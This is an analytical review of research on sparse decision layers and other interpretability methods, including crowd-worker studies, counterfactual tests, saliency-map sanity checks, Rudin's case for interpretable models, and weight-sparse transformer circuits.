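An image feature doesn't come with a list of words, so Wong and colleagues had crowd workers describe the features. They used the standard ResNet-50 here, with its dense layer and with a sparse one.

Photos of baseball players might all contain uniforms, grass and a fence, and any of these could activate a feature. Wong and colleagues therefore chose pairs of classes for which the same feature had a substantial weight, again more than 5% of the maximum. They showed the three photos from each class that activated the feature most. If the second class's photos showed fences but no uniforms or grass, the fence would probably be what activates the feature.

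The workers saw the names of both classes, such as "marimba" and "ice lolly". They said whether the six photos shared a prominent pattern and described it in their own words. For each class, they judged whether the pattern was part of the object or its surroundings. Wong and colleagues counted a pattern in the surroundings as a *spurious correlation*. They created tasks for 1,000 random pairs per layer and kept those with answers from at least three of five workers.

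Workers found a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for the dense one. The patterns they described most often involved colour and shape. They judged a smaller fraction of the sparse layer's patterns to be spurious. Perhaps the sparse layer relies less on surroundings, but the samples also differ, since workers could classify only the patterns they found.

Wong and colleagues chose their definition of "spurious" because people can apply it easily, but it doesn't determine whether a pattern is a fault. Water around a snorkel is reasonable evidence for a snorkel, even though it belongs to the surroundings. A classifier that relied on a manufacturer's logo would fail on other brands, although the logo is part of the object. The annotations are therefore a list of possible faults that a designer still has to check.

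### Changing the input to test an explanation

People can check a suspected pattern by adding it to an input and seeing whether the prediction changes. An input modified to change the prediction is called a *counterfactual*. Workers had associated chain-link fences with "ballplayer" and water with "snorkel". Wong and colleagues blended internet pictures of fences or water into a marked area of photos from other classes. The sparse model then predicted "ballplayer" for the photos with fences and "snorkel" for those with water.

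They report that adding such patterns consistently changed the sparse model's prediction and sometimes the dense model's. But they made the images by hand and give no success rate, so we can't compare the two layers on this test.

For film reviews, they could automate the process:

1. Find the features that count a word in the sentence as evidence for the predicted sentiment. Either the word activates a feature with a positive weight for that sentiment, or it lowers a feature with a negative weight.
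2. Pick one of these features and its word at random.
3. Replace the word with a random one that has the opposite effect on the same feature.

One word swap changed "something likable about the marquis" to "something irritating about the marquis" and lowered the sentiment score from 0.73 to 0.34. On sentences where a swap was available for both layers, the swaps flipped 73.1% ± 3.0 of the sparse layer's predictions and 52.2% ± 4 of the dense layer's.

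The 21-point gap shows that the sparse layer's word clouds are a better guide to what changes its predictions. The gap is again partly due to the random choice of feature. A dense layer uses all 768 of BERT's features, and a random choice often picks one that has little effect on the prediction.

The 73.1% figure is less impressive than it looks, because replacing a positive word with a negative one should often flip a sentiment classifier's prediction, and a person could think of such swaps without any explanation of the model. A useful control would replace the same word with a random negative word from a dictionary. If that flipped the prediction just as often, the feature's word cloud would add nothing to ordinary knowledge of English.

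### Errors that depend on one feature

A sparse layer can also show which feature tipped the model towards a wrong answer. Suppose the model predicts class p for an image of class l. For each feature i, Wong and colleagues compute

γᵢ = (Wₚᵢ − Wₗᵢ)fᵢ

The value γᵢ is how much more feature i adds to the wrong class's score than to the right class's. Setting the feature to zero reduces the wrong class's lead by γᵢ. The prediction becomes correct if γᵢ is larger than the original lead and no third class then scores higher than the right one.

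For the crow on the beach in the toy example, water's γ is 1.00. Gull's score is only 0.45 points higher than crow's, so removing water corrects the prediction.

Zeroing a single feature fixes over 30% of the sparse layer's ImageNet errors, according to the paper's main text, which doesn't name the network. The figure in the appendix is 26%, or 5,673 images, for the robust network used with crowd workers. Neither figure is compared with one for a dense layer, although the same formula works for dense layers. A dense layer's share would probably be lower, because its scores are spread over many more features, but we can't tell by how much.

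Zeroing the feature helps diagnose an error but does not fix the model. The formula uses the correct label, so it can explain only errors that someone has already found. Each image's error may come from a different feature, and a feature that causes one error may be needed for many correct predictions.

Wong and colleagues next tested whether people could see why the feature was active. They showed workers 1,330 of the 5,673 images, each with the synthesized images of two features. One was the feature that most favoured the correct class. The other was either the feature responsible for the error or, as a control, one chosen at random from the 2,048. The workers did not know either class. They had to select at least one pattern that matched the image, and if they selected both, they had to choose the better match.

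| Second feature | Matches the image | Matches better than the correct class's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the error | 70.70% ± 3.62 | 60.12% ± 3.77 |
| Random | 16.63% ± 2.91 | 10.58% ± 2.35 |

With a sparse layer, people can often see the pattern that misled the model. In one example, the model associated red tips with maracas. Wong and colleagues suggest adding training photos of maracas without red tips, but they did not test whether this reduces the errors.

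The control is easy to beat because a random feature will often be barely active on the image, whereas the responsible feature contributes strongly to the score. A harder control would be another feature that is just as active but did not cause the error. The experiment also doesn't test a dense layer, which might do equally well because it uses the same frozen features and synthesized images. The 70.7% is good evidence that the images describe the robust network's features, but it isn't evidence that sparsity helps.

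The more features two classes share in a sparse layer, the more often the model tends to confuse them. For instance, the robust network confuses piers with suspension bridges at rates of 16% in one direction and 24% in the other. A designer can look at the shared features to see what the two classes have in common. This analysis requires a sparse layer because in a dense layer every pair of classes shares all 2,048 features.

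### Do people use a simple model better?

Wong and colleagues' participants described features and predicted scores but did not use the model to make decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested how people use a simple linear model in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights and others only its predictions. All saw the same apartments, with the same predicted prices for nearly all of them, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

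People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, which agrees with the 2021 result for sparse layers. People who saw all eight weights of the eight-feature model were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights. But people who saw the two-feature model's weights did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights, even though accepting the model's predictions would have made people more accurate on average.

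Seeing the weights also made people worse at catching a large mistake. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a small one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected the price less than people who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted them from the odd layout. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. In the fourth, the difference returned, but it disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual layout.

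A warning about unusual inputs may therefore be as important as a short list of weights. The experiments do not carry over directly to deep features, because they used familiar features such as bathrooms. A person looking at a sparse decision layer first has to work out what each feature means, which could be even more distracting.

Other studies report mixed results on how much the number of features matters. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Narayanan and colleagues in which 100 participants responded more slowly to longer explanations and were less satisfied with them. By contrast, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected how well people identified the more accurate model. These results don't necessarily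 conflict, because comparing models is a different task from predicting what one model will do.

### Eight concepts or 32

In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) varied the length of explanations written as weighted sums of named concepts, the same form as a decision layer. They showed 125 crowd workers photos of scenes. Three groups ticked the concepts they saw from a list of 8, 16 or 32, and their ticks determined a score for each of four classes. A fourth group saw ten example images per class instead. The table shows how many of the concepts present people recognized and how often they reached the model's prediction.

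| Explanation | Seconds per photo | Concepts recognized | Model's prediction found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 | – | 60.0% |

People shown more concepts took longer and overlooked more, but they correctly identified the model's prediction about as often. The advantage over example images is also too small to be reliable. With about 31 people per group and large differences between individuals, each group's average is uncertain by around five points.

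For the groups with concepts, the last column is based on the scores their ticks produced. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photos for which the correct ticks give the model's prediction the highest score, so every error came from people misjudging which concepts were present. More than a third of the answers were wrong. A short, exact sum is of limited use if people give it different inputs from the model's. This problem is likely to be worse for unnamed deep features.

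### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation in 19 studies with 50 participants each. ProtoPNet is the closest of the four to a sparse decision layer. It compares parts of a photo with ten learned image patches, or *prototypes*, for each bird species, and adds up the weighted similarities.

People found 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions convincing, but also 53.6% of its wrong ones. When they saw explanations for four species side by side and had to pick the correct one, they succeeded 54.5% of the time on photos that the model classified correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. GradCAM, a post-hoc method that highlights areas of the image, reached 71.2% on the same kind of task, so building the explanation into the model did not make it easier for people to use.

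One likely reason is that ProtoPNet's similarity scores don't match what people see as similar. Kim and colleagues found no significant positive relationship between these scores and participants' ratings. Norrenbrock and colleagues cite a more extreme demonstration by Baniecki and Biecek, who showed that such a model can represent birds using only prototypes of cars. The explanation's arithmetic is still exact, but people can no longer make sense of its pictures.

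*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales without showing them the activation values that the model uses. HIVE therefore tested the pictures more than the full calculation. In the 2021 experiment on sparse layers, workers at least saw the weights.

Kim and colleagues also asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before people would choose it. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones. By this standard, losing about two points with a sparse ImageNet layer that uses 20 to 30 features per class would be acceptable, but losing 18 points with five frozen features would not. However, these are stated preferences from people who had just spent several minutes looking at explanations.

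### Catching a model's mistakes

More recent experiments test whether concise explanations improve people's decisions. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave concept bottleneck models to 12 people with expertise in dermatology and 104 Blackjack players. Some participants could change the concept scores and see how the prediction changed. The explanations brought people's choices closer to the model's but did not significantly improve accuracy. People also sometimes trusted the model when they should not have. The groups were small, and all the dermatology participants saw explanations, so that part of the study can't show what the explanations added.

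Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, with 705 people, in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* Their models feed six named concepts into a linear classifier, which is similar to a very sparse decision layer. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and another sorted photos of two kinds of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong on two of them. The table shows the participants' accuracy.

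| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the benefit came from having a model at all. Adding concepts to the label raised accuracy by two to four points, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The results for the model's mistakes are more encouraging but inconsistent. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the sparrow study found no such significant difference.

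About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Bogani and colleagues found that those who did reached 86% in the sparrow study, significantly more than the group with only labels. People who choose to use a tool may be more careful, so this comparison favours the concepts. But excluding the people who never changed the concepts did not improve the results for emails, which suggests that care doesn't fully explain the difference.

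*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also criticizes studies of this type for measuring how accurate people are with the model's help. That accuracy can change because people trust the model more or less, even if they understand it equally well. In image tasks, people can also make up for a poor explanation by looking at the image themselves. The 2021 experiment avoids the problem with trust by asking directly about the model's scores.

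The results of the sparrow and apartment experiments may differ because the models made mistakes for different reasons. The apartment model had the right number of bathrooms but gave it too much weight for an unusual layout, and knowing the weight did not help people notice the layout. The sparrow model could fail to detect a striped chest that was clearly visible in the photo. People changed 33% of the concepts that the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right, so they could often see where the error was. A sparse layer may therefore help most when its features have clear meanings and people can check their values against the input.

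The work covered here includes no comparable test of the models with five features per class. Norrenbrock and colleagues, for example, evaluate MonoQPM only with automatic measures. A QPM would suit a repeat of the 2021 experiment because workers could see all five features of a class instead of a random sample, and every feature would count equally.

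## Comparison with explaining a dense network after training

A sparse decision layer loses some accuracy, so it should offer something that a post-hoc explanation of the dense network does not. The simplest such explanation is a list of the features with the largest weights in the dense layer. It needs no new model, and lenders do something similar when they give an applicant the principal reasons for a decision. But the listed features may account for only a small part of the prediction.

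### Keeping only the heaviest features

Wong and colleagues tested such lists by deleting weights. For each class, they kept only the features with the largest weights (ten for images, five for text) and measured accuracy. They then deleted those features instead and measured accuracy again. The "top" columns show whether the listed features are enough for a correct prediction, and the "rest" columns show how well the layer does without them. All figures are percentages.

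| Task and network | Dense, all | Dense, top | Dense, rest | Sparse, all | Sparse, top | Sparse, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| ImageNet, wider ResNet | 77.07 | 72.42 | 48.75 | 73.48 | 73.45 | 0.91 |
| Places-10, ResNet-50 | 83.30 | 83.60 | 81.20 | 77.40 | 77.40 | 10.00 |
| SST, BERT | 91.51 | 53.10 | 91.28 | 90.37 | 90.37 | 50.92 |
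| Toxic comments, Toxic-BERT | 83.33 | 55.35 | 57.87 | 82.47 | 82.33 | 50.00 |
| Severe toxicity, Toxic-BERT | 71.53 | 50.00 | 50.14 | 67.57 | 50.00 | 50.00 |

On ImageNet with the standard ResNet-50, keeping only ten features per class lowers the sparse layer's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and the dense layer's by 15.6. The dense layer is almost as accurate with only the other 2,038 features as it is with those ten.

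The film reviews show most clearly that a list of a dense layer's most heavily weighted features can fail to explain its decisions. Used alone, the top five features classify reviews little better than guessing, and removing them leaves the layer as accurate as before. Someone who studied only those five would learn almost nothing about how the model classifies reviews.

On Places-10, however, the dense layer loses no accuracy when limited to ten features per class, and it is 6 points more accurate than the whole sparse layer. The wider ResNet also keeps most of its accuracy. A list of heavily weighted features can therefore summarize some dense networks well, and the deletion test can identify those networks with little compute. Even on Places-10, the features left after deleting the top ten reach 81.20% accuracy by themselves, so the list is one of several sets of features that are sufficient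 for classification. In the sparse layer, deleting the top ten reduces accuracy to 10.00%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

A sparse layer's top five features can also do no better than guessing, as with severe toxicity and two of Debiased-BERT's six labels.

The many results of exactly 50% suggest that deletion sometimes only shifts the scores in one direction. The test comments are balanced, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50.00%. Suppose the top five features add 4 points to the average toxicity score and the rest subtract 4. Deleting either group then pushes nearly every comment to one side of the threshold, even if the remaining terms still rank toxic comments above harmless ones. Adjusting the layer's constant after each deletion would show how much information is lost.

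### What each method explains

The more elaborate post-hoc methods answer different questions, so they are only partly rivals of a sparse layer.

| Method | What it explains | Scope | Must it match the computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Which parts of an image affect a class score | Local | Depends on the method |
| LIME | Which patches or words affect the output near one input | Local | No, it fits an approximation |
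| Concept vector | Whether a class score responds to a named concept | Usually global | No, the concept may not cause the prediction |
| Sparse decision layer | Which features add up to a class score | Both | Yes, for the final step of the sparse model |

A *concept vector* is a direction in a network's activation space meant to represent a concept, such as stripes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues learn such vectors from images with and without the concept. To explain a dense network, one can test whether moving its activations in that direction raises the score for a class such as "zebra". But if most of the striped images also show grassland, the direction may partly represent grass. Wong and colleagues point out that such concepts need not be causally linked to the prediction.

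Some post-hoc explanations are exact. GradCAM, which highlights areas of an image, is an example when someone applies it to the last grids of a ResNet-50. Each feature fᵢ is the average of 49 grid values mᵢₚ, so the score for class k is

yₖ = bₖ + Σₚ (1/49) Σᵢ Wₖᵢmᵢₚ

The part of this sum that belongs to position p is GradCAM's value for that position, before the method replaces negative values with zero. The map therefore divides the class score exactly among the 49 positions. But it merges 2,048 terms at each position into one number, so a reader can see where the evidence is and not what it consists of. (The location is also approximate, because each position in the grid depends on a large part of the image.)

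### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Other saliency methods have a less direct connection to the class score. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the decision layer. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could memorize but not use to classify new images. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests.

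Plain gradients, which measure how the class score responds to tiny changes in each pixel, passed both tests, and so did GradCAM. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values while tracing the score back to the pixels, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several groups of layers had become random. The signs of the values had changed, but a person looking at the picture could easily miss the difference.

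Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that explanations should depend on the network's weights, but argue that these tests are a poor way to rank methods. One reason is that random noise gets an excellent score, because two noise maps have nothing in common and so count as highly sensitive to the weights.

They also explain why a faithful map might change little when the upper layers are randomized. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so the lake should stay unmarked. In a ResNet-34, even the class scores remained correlated with the original ones after Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer, because the network has connections that bypass that layer.

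In a different test, Binder and colleagues blurred parts of an image and checked whether the saliency map predicted the effect on the model's output. Guided Backprop did better than the gradient methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that sanity-check results depend on the task, since plain gradients and Guided Backprop both pass a version with specially constructed images.

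Failing the original checks is therefore not enough to dismiss a method, but the criticism still matters for understanding the decision layer. A map that looks the same with a random decision layer may show where the network detects structure in a photo, but it can't show why the network scores "gull" higher than "crow".

### The reliability of LIME

The small linear model that LIME fits depends on which altered copies of the input LIME uses. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) distinguishes three properties of such explanations. *Fidelity* is how closely the small model matches the network, *stability* is how much the explanation changes when someone repeats or modifies the procedure, and *uncertainty* is what remains unknown about the explanation. Fidelity also differs from accuracy, because a faithful copy of a bad model reproduces its mistakes.

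Researchers have mostly responded to LIME's weaknesses by improving it. *ABLE* (2025) lists several variants that choose the altered copies more carefully. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces the linear model with a nonlinear one, which matches the original classifiers more closely and gives more stable results. However, a nonlinear explanation is harder to read than LIME's list of weights.

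Deliberate deception is a more serious problem. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that used only race or gender to make decisions, but LIME and the related method SHAP gave innocuous explanations for them. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. The attack matters most to an outside auditor who can't trust the developer, and much less to developers debugging their own model.

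A sparse layer would only partly protect that auditor. A developer can't fake the layer's weights if the auditor has the model, but a feature that depends on race might still look harmless. Geirhos and colleagues have shown that a developer can manipulate feature visualizations too.

### The sparse layer as a model and as a surrogate

A sparse layer's weights determine the final step of every prediction only if the sparse model is the one deployed. If the sparse model is used only to study the dense model, it is a *surrogate*, a simpler model that stands in for another, and its explanations can be wrong in the same way as LIME's.

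In the toy example with gulls and crows, the dense layer has weights for branches, but the sparse layer has none. A photo of a gull in a tree might have feature values of 1.0 for white plumage, 0.5 for black plumage, 0 for water and 2.0 for branches. Because of the branches, the dense layer gives gull a score of −0.10 and crow a score of 1.15, so it wrongly predicts "crow". The sparse layer gives gull 0.90 and crow 0.50, so it correctly predicts "gull". A designer who studied only the sparse layer would not find the dense layer's mistake or its cause.

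Two models with similar accuracy can still disagree on individual images. The dense and sparse ImageNet layers could disagree on anywhere from 1.8% to 54% of the test images, depending on how their errors overlap. The true figure is probably closer to the low end because the layers share the same features, but only a direct comparison of their predictions can confirm this. The sparse layer is also trained on the correct labels, not the dense layer's predictions. A designer who wants a surrogate for the dense model could instead fit the sparse layer to the dense model's probabilities, which should make the two agree more often.

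The best evidence that a finding about a sparse model can also hold for the original dense model comes from Debiased-BERT. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments that the sparse version had classified as toxic changed its classification to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases. The original dense model classified 62.2% of the same altered comments as non-toxic.

These two percentages measure slightly different things, because the dense model may have misclassified some of the comments before the word was added. If the comments came from the balanced test set, the models' overall accuracies imply that the dense model misclassified at most about 22% of them beforehand. The added word would then have changed its answer on at least 40% of the comments, so the dense model clearly shares the weakness. Wong and colleagues note that the problem was harder to spot in the dense layer itself, so the sparse layer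 is useful here for finding hypotheses to test on the dense model.

Without such a test, a surrogate can lead to a false accusation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica approximated its scores with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate that uses race can match the predictions of a model that does not.

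### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin argues more broadly that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly, not black boxes with separate explanations. Some of the premises behind this argument have stronger evidence than others.

Rudin writes that post-hoc "explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. If an explanation matches 90% of the time, users can't tell when it doesn't. This argument is convincing for surrogates that imitate a whole model. But an explanation of a single prediction can be exact without replacing the model, as when GradCAM divides up a class score.

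Explanations produced after training can leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photo of a dog, one explaining the score for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so they don't explain why the model prefers one class. People often miss this because researchers tend to show only the map for the correct class. A sparse layer does better because it gives different classes different lists of features.

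**A black box makes practical mistakes more likely.** COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who can't see the formula may not know this. When something goes wrong, the user has to check both the model and its explanation.

**Interpretable models can be just as accurate.** Rudin reports that a model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts arrests about as well as COMPAS. When data are limited, many different models usually have nearly the same accuracy. If this group of models, called the Rashomon set, is large enough, it probably contains a simple one. Rudin presents this as a likely explanation, not a proof, and most of the examples are tables whose columns already have clear meanings.

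Rudin therefore suggests a rule that no one should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require developers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

The accuracy premise is harder to defend for images. Rudin accepts that sparsity makes no sense for individual pixels and that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability. Sparse decision layers partly support the premise, since a model with five features per class comes within about a percentage point of the dense network's accuracy on ImageNet when its features are retrained. Rudin's example is a prototype network, but participants in the HIVE experiments found more than half of such a network's wrong predictions convincing.

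### The layers that remain unexplained

The main objection to calling a network with a sparse decision layer interpretable is that the earlier layers are still a black box. In ResNet-50, those layers hold 92% of the 25.6 million parameters. If a sparse layer with 30,000 nonzero weights replaces the dense decision layer, they hold 99.9% of the parameters that remain.

Describing the features still requires post-hoc tools, so Rudin's criticisms still apply. If a class uses five features and each description has a 90% chance of being right, all five are right only 59% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

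A sparse layer reduces this problem because each class needs only five or 20 feature descriptions instead of 2,048, which makes it practical to check each one by changing the input. This is an advantage over a dense layer, but much less than Rudin asks for when the features themselves might be at fault.

### Making the whole network sparse

A more ambitious approach is to make every layer sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code. They started with a dense network and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was nonzero. The paper mentions the 2021 sparse decision layer as related work.

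They then look for the *circuit* behind a task, the smallest part of the network that can still do it. Across 20 simple tasks, circuits in a sparse model are on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts text equally well. One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether a quotation should close with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark and another detects its type. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type to the end.

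Understanding a circuit also let Gao and colleagues predict a mistake. One sparse model judges how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal, and the model did fail on such lists. Dense models of similar ability also failed on them, which suggests that a sparse model can reveal weaknesses of dense ones.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, both to train and to run. By contrast, fitting a sparse decision layer to ImageNet takes a few hours and adds no computation when the network runs. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the computation needed for training a "terrible cost". The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes it as a limitation,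 along with the difficulty of keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Limiting how many neurons can be active at once, rather than how many weights are nonzero, also reduces performance. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), small models trained on children's stories predict text better when more neurons can be active.

### Can people read a fully sparse network?

Even in a sparse network, most individual weights are hard to interpret. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". The rule counted only if it also explained most of the weight's effect on new text.

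By the strictest measure, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had a short description that worked reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparsity therefore helps a great deal, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack such a description. Some of these weights may have too little effect to describe.

Small circuits can also be misleading. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then tested the circuit-finding method on a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The method still found a circuit of only about 30 components that was right more than 95% of the time, although there was no reason to expect the original model to have learned this rule.

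In another test, the full model usually chose the right pronoun even when a sentence contained two names of the same gender, but many of the extracted circuits almost always got these sentences wrong. Drori attributes these errors to the extraction method, not to sparse training itself. This is another form of the surrogate problem, because the extracted circuit is a new, smaller model that can behave differently from the network it came from.

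Gao and colleagues face the same problem when they use sparse models to study dense ones. They train a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. This is stronger evidence than similar accuracy because it shows that the same change has the same effect in both models. However, Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

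Making only part of an existing network sparse takes less computation. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of links through which a trained language model's attention heads pass information between words. A model with 7 billion parameters kept only 0.44% of these links, while its prediction loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for specific tasks needed up to 100 times fewer connections. The other layers stay dense, so the result shows where information goes more clearly than what the network does with it.

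Dense networks may also be easier to study than proponents of sparse training assume. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits in ordinary language models are about as sparse when described with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. If a task already depends on few neurons, post-hoc tools can find a short explanation without retraining the model.
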